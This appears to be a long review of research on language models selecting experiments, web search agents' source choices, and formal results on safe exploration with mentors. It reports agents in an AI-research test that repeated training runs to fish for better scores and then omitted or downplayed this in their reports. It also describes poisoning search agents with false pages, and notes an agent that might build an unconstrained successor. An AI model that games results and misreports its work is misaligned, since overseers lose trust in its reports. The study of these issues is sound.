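A language model can propose experiments based on the existing literature, the results so far, or both. If it uses only the literature, the results don't influence its next proposals, so the loop is not really closed, however good the proposals are.

Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, tested this by scrambling the results. They used data from finished experiments in which biologists had switched off one gene at a time and measured the effect on the cell. People set the question, such as which genes change the production of a certain immune signal. The model's task was to find "hits", the genes with a large effect, by choosing 128 genes in each of five rounds.

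In the scrambled version, the model received each gene paired with another gene's result. An experimenter who relied on the results should do much worse when they are scrambled. On one dataset, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 59.4 hits with the true results and 57.6 with the scrambled ones. On three of the other four datasets, it did slightly better with the scrambled results.

Random choice would have found about 23 hits on the first dataset, so Claude was good at guessing which genes mattered, but it didn't appear to learn from the experiments. Two classical methods, one of them related to the upper-confidence rule for slot machines, nearly always beat two smaller language models. They did not consistently beat Claude, which found more hits than either method on three of the five datasets. Over only five rounds, background knowledge can help more than the ability to learn from results.

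Later results are more favourable to language models. *Beyond Fixed Acquisition Functions* (2026) contrasts Gupta's finding with work by Wainrib and colleagues, who reported gains from feedback beyond what prior knowledge provides. In *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026), Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues tested newer models on 20 datasets from CRISPR screens, which use gene editing to test thousands of genes. The models chose 100 genes in each of ten rounds, about 5% of the candidates. The table gives the number of hits as a multiple of the number random choice would find.

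| Method | Results shown | Results withheld |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 4.00 | 3.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.71 | 4.38 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.81 | – |
| AssayFormer (trained on past screens) | 4.83 | – |
| Gemini for three rounds, then AssayFormer | 5.67 | – |

The two language models tested with and without results made only modest use of them. Gemini kept about nine tenths of its advantage over random choice when it never learned whether the genes it chose were hits. Withholding results is also a gentler test than Gupta's, which scrambled them and so could mislead a model.

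Some of the apparent background knowledge may be memorized, since the screens date from after 2021 and their published findings could be in a 2026 model's training data. Memorization would raise the model's score before it is given any experimental results and leave less for it to learn from them. It would not help with a new disease or an unstudied cell type.

Edwards and colleagues trained AssayFormer, a small network, on 1,349 earlier screens. In the last stage of training, they rewarded it only for hits beyond those found by a version that could not see any results. This pushes the network to learn from the current experiment instead of choosing genes that are often hits. In one screen, seeing the results for the first 300 genes raised the number of hits in its next batch from 7 to 11.

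In the best arrangement, a language model chose the first three batches, when there were few results to learn from, and AssayFormer chose the rest. Together they found 27.7% of all the hits. Gemini alone started well, but its progress leveled off in later rounds.

*Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026) also splits the work between a language model, which proposes hypotheses, and a program, which picks the experiments by expected information gain. The system generally made better predictions when the language model could see how well earlier hypotheses had fitted the data. People might get more from a language model by asking it for explanations and leaving the choice of experiment to a calculation.

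Giving a language model more control does not necessarily help. *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (2026) let a model edit a prediction program, including the rule for what to measure next, and revise its edits as results arrived. Across 36 assays, full control had no detectable advantage over random edits on the main measure, how well the program ranked all the candidates. Whether the edits helped depended on the goal, and repeated feedback had no clear benefit over a single recommendation.

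Language models also did poorly in *SlowLab* (2026), which simulates a year of irreversible experiments. Three scored well below a conventional optimisation program on 48 test sites. However, the program had a model of the problem fitted to earlier data, which the language models lacked. The three language models were also all "Flash" versions, which are usually smaller and cheaper than a developer's best model.

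### Choosing experiments in AI research

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report a test by the research group Epoch AI in which agents chose which ideas and experiments to try. People set the goal of inventing a training method that would beat a strong existing one. The agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

Epoch AI compared the results of two agents, Sol and Fable 5, with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method humans recently invented in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. The figure was 15% after adjusting for the extra time and counting only the part of the method within the rules. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

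The agents' choice of experiments was part of the problem. When they stopped making progress, both repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. If a useless method gives slightly different results each time, the best of ten runs will look like an improvement. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its report. Sol did not mention its repeats in its report at all.

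Repeating an experiment can be good practice because it shows how much the results vary, but these agents used repeats to raise a number. An agent that controls both the experiments and the report can mislead people without inventing data, just by choosing which runs to do and which to mention.

Implementing a good idea was also an obstacle. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out during the test and appeared to remember the SDPO paper, but neither fully matched the original. Astra scored highest by rebuilding part of the method, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several negative results. An agent in the main test might therefore have had a good idea and abandoned it because of a faulty implementation. The test also covers only one invention, so the percentages may not hold for other problems.

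One way to choose better experiments is to predict their results first. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) tests such predictions on more than 2,600 records of AI experiments, which used over 171,000 hours of processor time. Giving a model knowledge drawn from earlier experiments improved its ranking of new ones, sometimes more than switching models or allowing longer reasoning.

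*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes deciding what to try as a remaining bottleneck and trains a model to make proposals that a predictor rates highly. The predictor can be wrong about proposals unlike any experiment on record. To keep it accurate, the system regularly runs some of the top-rated proposals and gives the predictor the measured results. Without this check, the model could learn to write proposals that get high ratings but perform poorly when run.

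### Who posed the problem

The model did not choose the questions behind the maths results that OpenAI published in October 2026. Mathematicians had already decided what was worth proving. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026) reports that the manuscripts contained solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) says that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each.

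The model still had to choose which intermediate results to prove, and a long proof can require many such choices. But OpenAI did not need a system that could tell which problems were promising, because each attempt took few resources and it could try all of the thousands of problems and publish the successes. A laboratory that can run only nine experiments cannot test every candidate in this way.

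Research questions without a checkable answer are harder to delegate to AI systems. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that most tests of AI research use narrow tasks where success is easy to verify, and presents two case studies of more open-ended work. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions from unpublished papers, so the agents did not choose what to study. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

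Some systems set their own goals in worlds that people have built. In *The Artificial Experimentalist*, Cvjetko, Hartl and colleagues (2026) trained an agent called CARL in Lenia, a simulated grid where simple rules produce lifelike moving patterns. CARL picks a goal at the start of each episode, then adds or removes activity in a few cells to reach it. It found stable patterns more often than simpler search methods did. CARL's choice of questions is limited, since people designed both the way it generates goals and the rewards for reaching them.

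Anthropic's search for new enzymes is the hardest case to classify. In September 2026, the company said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

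Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not read them, The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). This addresses how the Copenhagen work might have reached the agents, but not how much people steered them. If someone told the agents which family of enzymes to examine, then a person chose the question and the agents chose only the searches. A full record of the instructions, including any that people added during the 21 hours, would show whether that happened.

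## Audits of the sources that search agents choose

The Claude agents that looked for enzymes searched DNA databases. Assistants such as ChatGPT search the web, where a search engine determines which pages they see and many authors want their pages to be picked.

### From a question to a citation

Suppose the owner of the mailbox asks an assistant whether a delivery company really sends emails about unpaid customs fees. The assistant's answer can take five steps:

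1. The model decides whether to search or to answer from memory.
2. It writes one or more queries, such as "customs fee email scam".
3. A search engine looks for matches in its index, the store of pages it knows about, and returns a ranked list with extracts.
4. The model opens some of the pages, unless the extracts are long enough to use directly.
5. It writes the answer and cites some of what it found.

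The search engine performs only the third step, but that step limits the two that follow. The harness can influence all five steps, for example through instructions about when to search.

*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) followed this process in 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of four assistants.

| Assistant | Queries per prompt | Pages returned per prompt | Share of returned pages cited |
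|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.1 | 43 | 13% |
| Claude | 1.8 | 17 | 20% |
| Grok | 4.6 | 41 | 2% |
| DeepSeek | 2.6 | 14 | 34% |

Users ask different assistants different things, so Amani and colleagues also sent the same 1,000 prompts to models through the developers' APIs. GPT-5.3-chat used search on 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. Searching more often did not guarantee better answers. On the prompts where each model had used search, a language model judge rated GPT-5.3-chat's factual accuracy at 3.5 out of 5 with search and 2.8 without, and Claude's at 3.3 with search and 3.4 without.

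Changing the model affected these numbers more than changing the instructions about when to search. OpenAI's older o4-mini ran searches on 634 prompts with its own instructions and 478 with GPT-5.3-chat's, while GPT-5.3-chat ran searches on at most 169. In AM-Bench, by contrast, the harness affected how often agents asked for information more than the model did.

A model can choose its sources through the wording of its queries. In *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the data that ChatGPT's website sends during an answer, including the queries and candidate pages. When users asked in Chinese, GPT-5.5 Instant searched only in English in 70% of runs, which probably ruled out most Chinese pages before the search engine ranked anything. GPT-5.4 Thinking averaged 12 queries per answer. It restricted the search to a particular website in 25% of its queries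 in the first round and 55% in later rounds. With this restriction, the model chooses the publisher, though the search engine still ranks the pages within that site.

### How many sources, and which ones

Published counts of cited sources vary widely, even for the same product. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports an average of 14.7 cited sources per ChatGPT answer and 7.3 per Gemini answer. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026), which covers 396,188 citations from June to September 2026, reports the opposite order, with 2.0 pages for ChatGPT and 10.1 for Gemini. The two audits used different questions and probably different versions of the products. In the second audit, 64% of ChatGPT's citations led to brands' own websites, compared with 17% of Gemini's.

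Audits of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its ordinary results, can compare the sources a summary cites with the ordinary results for the same query. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found that the summaries' citations were less concentrated. The 100 most common sites received about 57% of those citations but 72% of the links on the first page of ordinary results.

Google's ordinary search results and its AI answers share few sources. A common measure of overlap is Jaccard similarity, the number of shared sources divided by the number of distinct sources in both lists. Two lists of nine pages that share three have a similarity of 3/15, or 0.2. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026), the similarities between Google's ordinary results, AI Overviews and Gemini ranged from 0.10 to 0.24 on debate questions. All three returned about nine sources on average, so differences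 in length do not explain the low overlap. *User First Intelligence* (2026) summarises several audits, including one of 55,393 queries in which nearly 30% of the domains in AI Overviews were missing from the first page of results.

A system can choose more credible sites than ordinary search on average and still do worse on a subject where credibility matters a great deal, such as medicine. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* found that the summaries cited more credible domains than the first page of results did, on a score that leaves out many social platforms and brands' own sites. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) points the other way for medical questions. AI Overviews cited 44% of the pages in the ordinary top five. They cited commercial health publishers more often than the ordinary results did, and government health services and academic hospitals less often.

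A platform's ownership may also affect which assistants cite it. Baijiahao, a publishing platform owned by Baidu, appeared as a source only in Baidu's assistant, Wenxin, according to *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026).

### Whether the cited page supports the claim

*DeepTRACE* (2025) separates two measures of citation quality. Citation accuracy is the share of an answer's citations whose page supports the sentence they are attached to. Thoroughness is the share of all possible correct citations that the answer includes. If four of an answer's seven citations are correct, and it could have given ten correct ones, its accuracy is 4/7 and its thoroughness is 4/10. An agent can raise its accuracy by citing sources only for the easiest claims.

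*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites results from DeepResearch Bench, a 2025 set of 100 research tasks. The share of citations that supported their sentences ranged from 78% for OpenAI's research agent to 94% for Claude with search. The paper also cites a harder test, with 100 tasks based on real requests to Perplexity, in which the best system scored 65% for citation quality.

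Amani and colleagues split each answer into single claims and had a model check them against the text of the pages. Between 30% and 46% of claims had support in the citation next to them. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14% to 53% had support only in pages that the agent had retrieved but not cited, and at least 15% had no support in any page it had found. A list of citations is therefore an incomplete record of what the agent used. Readers also seldom check it. *User First Intelligence* cites a 2025 finding that people clicked a link inside an AI summary in 1% of visits to pages with such a summary.

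### What makes a model prefer one source

Audits can't show why an agent picked a page, because pages that are relevant, recent and well known also tend to rank high in search results. Controlled tests can separate the effects of these features by changing one at a time.

In 2024, Wan and colleagues found that models given conflicting evidence favoured the page that addressed the question most directly and gave less weight to signs of credibility such as scientific references. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a critical survey, still ranks relevance and position as the most reliable influences.

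Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar (2026), in *What Gets Cited*, gave six models pairs of product reviews that differed in one of 18 features and recorded which review each model cited first. In 252,000 trials, being on topic and coming first in the list had a very large effect in every model. Stating a price and having a recent date rather than an old one also helped in every model, but the size of these effects varied widely, and the effect of price was only moderate in two models. Evidence for the review's claims generally helped less, and layout hardly mattered.

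A page's position in the search results mattered much less in a more realistic test. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *CITECHOICE*, saved a GPT-5.4 agent's searches on everyday questions. The agent cited 85% of the pages that first appeared at the top of a list and 43% of those that first appeared in fifth place. They then took pairs of pages that supported the same fact, swapped their places in the saved results, and had the model write the answer again. A higher place raised a page's chance of being cited by 7.9 percentage points in the main test and had no effect in a second. Most of the original gap therefore probably arose because search engines put better pages first, although the gap and the effect of swapping were measured on different sets of pages and are not strictly comparable.

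The two studies are compatible. Most answers in Vishwakarma and colleagues' test cited a single page, so usually only one of the two reviews could be cited. Selvam and Ghosh's agent typically cited six pages. Selvam and Ghosh also found that rewriting a page with headings and lists increased its citations by half a citation per answer, but had no clear effect on whether the agent cited it at all.

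A false date can change how a model ranks a passage. Fang, Tao and Chen (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, added invented dates to passages and asked seven models, all now old, to rank the passages. The dates reversed up to 25% of the models' preferences between equally relevant passages.

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on equivalent news stories labelled with different outlets' names. Several models, especially the larger ones, consistently preferred certain outlets. When the models chose among real articles on 3,855 events, swapping the outlets' names shifted which articles they chose. Instructing the models not to favour any outlet did little to reduce this preference and sometimes strengthened it.

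The models' preferences among sources can be sensible. The models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for papers on health but only 19% of the time for papers on computer vision. However, their preferences also depend partly on how a source's name is written. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its full name and 53% of the time under its social media handle.

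Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, used invented sources and facts so that models could not rely on their training data. Thirteen open models generally gave the most weight to claims from government agencies, then newspapers, then individuals. Showing the same social media user's claim twice was enough to reverse this order, even though the repetition added no evidence.

Newer models vary more. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave the model two sources that contradicted each other and told it how often each had been right before. They swapped the accuracy records and measured, in percentage points, how much the model's choices changed. They also varied whether the supporting reports came from independent observations.

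| Model | Identified the more reliable source | Effect of swapping records | Effect of independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 88 | 27 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 | 55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 | 70 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 | 0 |

All six models could identify the source with the better record, but they differed widely in whether they acted on it. Asking a model which sources are reliable is therefore a poor way to predict which ones it will follow. These conflicts have no correct answer, so the table shows what influences each model's choices but doesn't measure the quality of those choices.

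**Machine authorship.** Evidence is mixed on whether search agents prefer machine-written sources, and any preference may come partly from the search engine. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) describes how search models can learn from their training data to treat surface features of machine-written text as signs of relevance. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), a language model judging relevance did not give higher scores to passages that another model had rewritten. But *User First Intelligence* refers to an audit in which AI Overviews cited machine-written pages more often than human-written pages of the same rank, on questions about subjects such as health and money. It also reports that a detector classed about 16% of the sources in *Synthetic Sources?* as machine-written, though that figure depends on the detector's error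 rate.

### Pages written to attract search agents

Companies already adapt their pages to these preferences, a practice called generative engine optimisation. Vishwakarma and colleagues at the software company Sprinklr turned their results into a checklist for marketing teams, with advice such as stating prices and keeping dates current. Some of these changes make pages more useful, but a publisher can also change a date without updating anything else.

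Political groups can benefit in the same way, whether or not they write for chatbots. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports an audit by NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability ratings for news sites. NewsGuard asked seven chatbots about elections, and 48% of the 168 answers cited at least one partisan site that looked like a local newspaper. Only one answer identified such a site as partisan. The audit does not show whether the models preferred these sites or found few other pages on local races.

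A campaign may not need its own website. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) cites a study in which about 30% of the citations in answers to political queries led to user-generated content.

Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, measured how much one false page can reduce agents' accuracy. They generated 15,476 articles about invented events and gave agents a search tool and 587 questions. In half the runs, they put a false but plausible article at the top of the first results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65% to 18%, even though it could still find the true articles. It made 6.6 tool calls per question, versus 6.5 without the false article, so it rarely looked further when sources conflicted. In a small sample, people's accuracy fell only from 98% to 93%. GPT-5 was the newest model tested, and newer models may well be harder to mislead. The test also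 covers only attackers who have already reached the top of the results.

Getting an optimised page into the search results at all is a real obstacle. *SAGEO Arena* (2026) points out that most tests of page optimisation give the page directly to the model, so they don't test whether a search engine would select it. Search engines also provide some defence. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) cites work by Chen and colleagues, who found that search engines filter out traditional search spam but not text designed to influence the language model.

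Researchers have measured a few defences in the model itself:

- **Training against repetition.** Schuster and colleagues trained a small model to give the same answer whether or not a claim was repeated. Together with a prompt to consider credibility, this cut the effect of repetition by up to 79% and kept at least 72.5% of the model's original preferences between sources.
- **A rule for weighing evidence.** Zhang and colleagues gave models a structured record of the evidence, then added a principle for weighing it. The principle made two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters respond more strongly to the sources' records, by 39 and 47 points, but a smaller model showed no comparable change.
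- **A specific instruction.** When Khan and colleagues told GPT-4.1 Nano to prioritise price, it chose the cheapest seller on Amazon 70% of the time, up from 48%.

Telling a model what to look for seems to work better than telling it to ignore a bias. But these tests used small or older models on constructed choices, and none tested the defence against someone who knows about it and writes pages to get around it.

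### Separating the model from the search engine

An external audit can show which sources a product presents to its users, and that is enough to warn people that a medical summary relies on commercial publishers. It usually can't show that the model chose those sources. In Amani and colleagues' data, Reddit and YouTube dominated the search results that ChatGPT and Grok received but were absent from Claude's. If Claude never cites Reddit, that may be because its search engine never returns it.

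Comparing two versions of a product does not solve this, because the developer may have changed the index, the ranking and the harness along with the model. Results also vary by chance. Jiang and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 Instant each of 80 questions 20 times, and 45% of the candidate pages for a question turned up in only one run. When Selvam and Ghosh regenerated answers from the same saved search results, 15% of the decisions about whether to cite a page changed. Auditors who ask each question only once can easily mistake such variation for a change in policy.

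Researchers often test a model through its API because that gives them more control, but the results may not match how the product behaves. In *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of mental health questions, GPT-5.4 mini cited 31 domains in total through the API, while ChatGPT cited 641 in English alone. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) reports that on one set of questions, only 4% of the cited pages appeared in both the API's answers and the chat website's. Jiang and colleagues combined the API's candidate pages with five pages of Google results and found only 26% of the pages that GPT-5.5 Instant had cited.

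The logs also have gaps. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025) warns that some developers, OpenAI in particular, seem to remove pages from the log before outsiders see it. If a page is missing, the search engine may never have returned it, or the model may have read and rejected it.

Researchers can isolate the model's choice only by holding the search results fixed, as Selvam and Ghosh did. They could do this because they built their own agent around GPT-5.4 and a commercial search service, so their results describe that agent and not ChatGPT. A developer could run the same test on its own product by saving the full list of candidate pages for a sample of questions, then changing only the model or only the order of the pages.

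## Formal results on safe exploration and asking for help

An agent that opens a misleading web page can open another, but some queries are irreversible, such as testing whether a command deletes a mailbox or how fast a car can take an icy bend.

### Two doors

Suppose an agent stands in a corridor with two identical doors. One leads to a room that pays $1 a turn for the rest of the game, and the other ends the game. Staying in the corridor pays 60 cents a turn. The agent can find out which door is which only by opening one.

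Over 100 turns, an agent that knew the right door would earn about $100. Staying in the corridor earns $60 and opening a random door earns $50 on average, so staying is better. But it still earns $40 less than knowing the right door would, and $80 less over 200 turns. A gambler with two slot machines can do much better, because the gambler learns from a losing play and can play again.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call a similar choice the "Heaven or Hell" problem. Theorists usually want an agent's regret to be sublinear, meaning that its average loss per turn shrinks towards zero. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) points out that traps make this impossible without further assumptions, even if the agent need only consider a finite number of environments.

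Most proofs about reinforcement learning therefore assume that the agent can always get back to where it was, or that someone resets it from time to time. The second assumption holds in the ARC-AGI-3 games, where a player can restart a level, but not in surgery, where a robot's mistake can injure a patient permanently.

### Why guaranteed optimality is dangerous

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, drop both assumptions and ask what happens to an agent that still has a strong guarantee, asymptotic optimality. In any environment, the agent's expected future reward must eventually approach the best possible from its current position. This guarantee is weaker than sublinear regret. An agent that has opened the wrong door satisfies it, because nothing it could do from there would earn more.

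They proved that such an agent will, with probability 1, end up destroyed or incapacitated. "Incapacitated" means that the agent has permanently lost any real chance of destroying itself, like a robot locked in a padded room. This doesn't limit a chess program, but in the real world, where even a pen can be dangerous, an agent that can't reach anything dangerous can't do much.

The theorem applies only if the guarantee covers every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, including those whose rules change after a million steps. It also assumes "No Heaven", meaning that the agent's true environment offers no way to earn nearly the maximum reward forever. The three best-known agents with the guarantee end up the same way even without this assumption.

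The proof shows that the agent must keep trying everything again and again. Suppose it presses a button ten times, with bad results, and never presses it again. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen but pays the maximum reward forever after the eleventh press. The agent would not be optimal in that environment, which contradicts the guarantee. So it must press the button an eleventh time, and by the same argument a twelfth, and so on forever. If each press has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, it has a 37% chance of surviving 100 presses and a 0.7% chance of surviving 500.

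One of the three recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely but could not be sure without jumping.

The theorem puts no limit on how long the agent can survive. If the fatal button has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the agent and the agent presses it once a day, the agent will probably last for hundreds of thousands of years. Designers can also avoid the result by not requiring the guarantee. But an agent that maximises expected reward under its current beliefs may stop exploring, as another of the paper's examples shows. A safe button always pays 50 cents. A second button pays nothing until some unknown turn and $1 from then on, and the agent starts with a 50% probability that it will never pay. With each turn counting for 10% less than the one before, trying the second button at the start raises the agent's expected average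 from 50 cents to 59. But if the agent tries it on turn 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will never pay rises to 99%. Another try would reduce the expected average to less than 46 cents, so the agent stops trying and will never find out if the button starts paying on turn 150.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

An agent can also learn from someone who already knows which actions to avoid. Mentee, an agent proposed by Cohen, Catt and Hutter, never explores by itself. It sometimes hands control to a mentor, either a person or a trusted program, and does so more often when it expects to learn more from watching.

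Requests become rare because the agent has a limited amount to learn. Suppose its initial uncertainty about the environment and the mentor is 100 bits, and it asks only when it expects to gain at least 1 bit. It can ask no more than about 100 times on average, however long it runs. Mentee's rule is more gradual than this cutoff, but the proof also relies on the limited amount there is to learn. In the limit, Mentee performs at least as well as its mentor would and almost never asks.

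Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a 10-by-10 grid with traps, where an agent that entered a trap lost 30 points a turn forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee scored higher than its mentor and higher than three agents with the optimality guarantee, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps. However, only its exploration is safe, and when it acts for itself it may still enter a trap because it has generalised badly.

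Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, deal with that risk by making the agent pessimistic. The agent ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the most likely ones until together they cover more than a set share of its belief, say 95%. It then picks the plan with the best worst case among those models. Suppose a familiar door pays 0.6 a turn and the agent has three models of an unfamiliar one:

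| Model of the unfamiliar door | Probability | Reward per turn |
|---|---|---|
| Good room | 90% | 0.9 |
| Fairly good room | 7% | 0.8 |
| Trap | 3% | 0 |

At 95% pessimism, the agent considers only the first two models. The unfamiliar door has a worst case of 0.8, so the agent opens it. At 98%, the agent must also consider the model with the trap, which lowers the worst case to 0, so it chooses the familiar door. If every available action has a worst case of 0, the agent hands over to its mentor. It also hands over at random when the mentor seems likely to earn much more than the agent could.

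The designers don't have to define a catastrophe in advance. For any event that has never happened, one of the agent's models matches the real world exactly, except that all rewards stop once the event occurs. Until the event happens, no observation can count against this model, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably keep it in the set it considers. Cohen and Hutter proved that such an agent will probably never be the first to cause the event, as long as a program could recognise the event within set limits on time and memory. The agent still learns to earn at least as much reward as the mentor, and the probability that it hands control to the mentor goes to zero.

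The agent can't tell a good novelty from a bad one, so it avoids both. Finding the worst case over all those models is also intractable except in very simple settings.

### How rare the requests are in practice

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a simpler agent with a more precise guarantee. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes a reward of −L is possible, for some large L. After a long run of good rewards, it therefore expects that trying something new could gain it little and lose it a lot. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected reward falls to −1 or below.

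If the agent assigns probability p to a disaster that gives a reward of −L forever, its expected reward is at most 1 − (L + 1)p. With L at 999, this bound falls to −1 when p is 0.2%. A larger L makes the agent more cautious.

The mentor also takes over at random, so that the agent can learn from it. The chance that a random takeover starts on a given step is 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step 1,000,000. The agent's losses shrink at a similar rate. The number of steps, out of the first T, on which the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows slightly faster than T^(2/3).

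These takeovers last longer as time goes on, so the mentor's share of the work falls more slowly than you would expect from the 1%. For an agent that discounts future rewards by 1% per step, a takeover around step one million lasts about 230 steps, and the mentor is in control about 70% of the time. The mentor's share falls to about a quarter around step one billion and 4% around step one trillion. Ebtekar and Cohen chose this schedule for the proof, and a practical version could use another, but "vanishing" requests for help can clearly take a very long time to become rare.

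To guarantee that the agent is never the first to cause an event, L has to double for every extra bit in the shortest program that recognises the event. If that program has 100 bits, L must be more than 10³⁰, and the mentor then takes over if a permanent disaster has a probability of even two in 10³⁰. The proven limit on the number of takeovers rises in proportion to L, so when L is this large it hardly limits them.

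Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that no computer can run the agent exactly. They also warn that it might build a successor without the handcuffs, which the mentor may be unable to stop.

### Asking only in unfamiliar situations

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses a method that doesn't require a probability for every possible world. In each round, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor what to do. Its score is the probability of getting through all the rounds without a catastrophe. This is a demanding measure, since an agent that is 99.9% safe in each round has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds.

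The agent can reuse the mentor's answers because of an assumption called local generalisation. Under this assumption, if the mentor's action was right in one situation, the added risk of taking it in another is at most proportional to the difference between the two situations.

This assumption alone is not enough. Suppose a million situations are spread evenly along a line divided into 10,000 equal stretches. In each stretch one of two actions is right, and the answer for one stretch reveals nothing about the next. An agent that asks about only 500 stretches has to guess in the others and will be wrong about half the time, making about 475,000 mistakes. If each mistake adds a 1-in-40,000 chance of catastrophe, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is below one in 100,000. A perfect mentor would have caused no catastrophes. Plaut and colleagues proved that in the worst case, any agent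 whose requests for help become rare is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

The result changes if the mentor follows a rule from a known class that is simple enough to learn, such as a single cut-off. Their algorithm then works as follows:

1. The agent keeps a weight for each rule the mentor might be following, and occasionally asks at random to update the weights.
2. In other rounds, it picks a rule at random, favouring those with high weights, and looks up the action that the rule recommends.
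3. If it has a record of the mentor taking that action in a similar enough situation, it takes the action.
4. If not, it asks.

The random requests keep mistakes rare, and the similarity check limits how much risk each one adds. Together they make both the share of rounds with a request and the total extra risk of catastrophe go to zero as the number of rounds grows. How quickly this happens depends on how many numbers are needed to describe a situation. The table gives the rates from the proof without constants and logarithms, so it is mainly useful for comparing rows.

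| Numbers describing a situation | Requests in a million rounds | Extra risk in a million rounds | Requests in a trillion rounds | Extra risk in a trillion rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 25% | 6% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 72% | 52% | 52% | 27% |

When a situation is described by ten numbers, the guarantee rules out almost nothing even after a trillion rounds, and describing a hospital patient or a street scene usually takes far more than ten.

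The 2024 agent only has to avoid catastrophe, which it could often do without doing anything useful. In the follow-up, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues prove that an agent can also get nearly as much reward as its mentor in a world with irreversible actions and infinitely many states, while its requests for help again become rare. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts in the same state and then acts independently, so an agent that falls into a trap can't count as successful.

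For cases where no mentor is available, *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) lets the agent do nothing instead of asking for help. The agent experiments only where a mistake can't be catastrophic. This works if enough situations are close to familiar ones. If every situation is far from anything familiar, the agent has no safe way to start learning, and sublinear regret is again impossible.

### What the mentor has to be like

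All the agents with mentors inherit the mentor's mistakes, so a guarantee that an agent will drive nearly as safely as its mentor, for example, is of little use if the mentor crashes once a month. Plaut and colleagues suggest that people should perhaps avoid a high-stakes application if nobody can perform it safely.

The mentor doesn't have to be brilliant, though. Mentee's mentor in the grid avoided traps but otherwise moved at random. The mentor also doesn't have to recognise every dangerous plan. A careful pilot who has never considered some fatal sequence of switches might not spot the danger if an autopilot proposed that sequence, but would be very unlikely to carry it out unprompted. Proofs that rely on what the mentor would do therefore need assumptions that are easier to satisfy than those of a scheme where a supervisor has to veto bad actions.

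The mentor has to answer immediately, and in Plaut, Zhu and Russell's model it has to follow a fixed policy, which people don't always do. A mentor may also be safe only in situations that its own actions lead to. A pilot who never enters a steep dive may not know how to recover if the autopilot hands over control during one. Ebtekar and Cohen mention this problem, since their mentors have to act in situations created by the agent's earlier actions.

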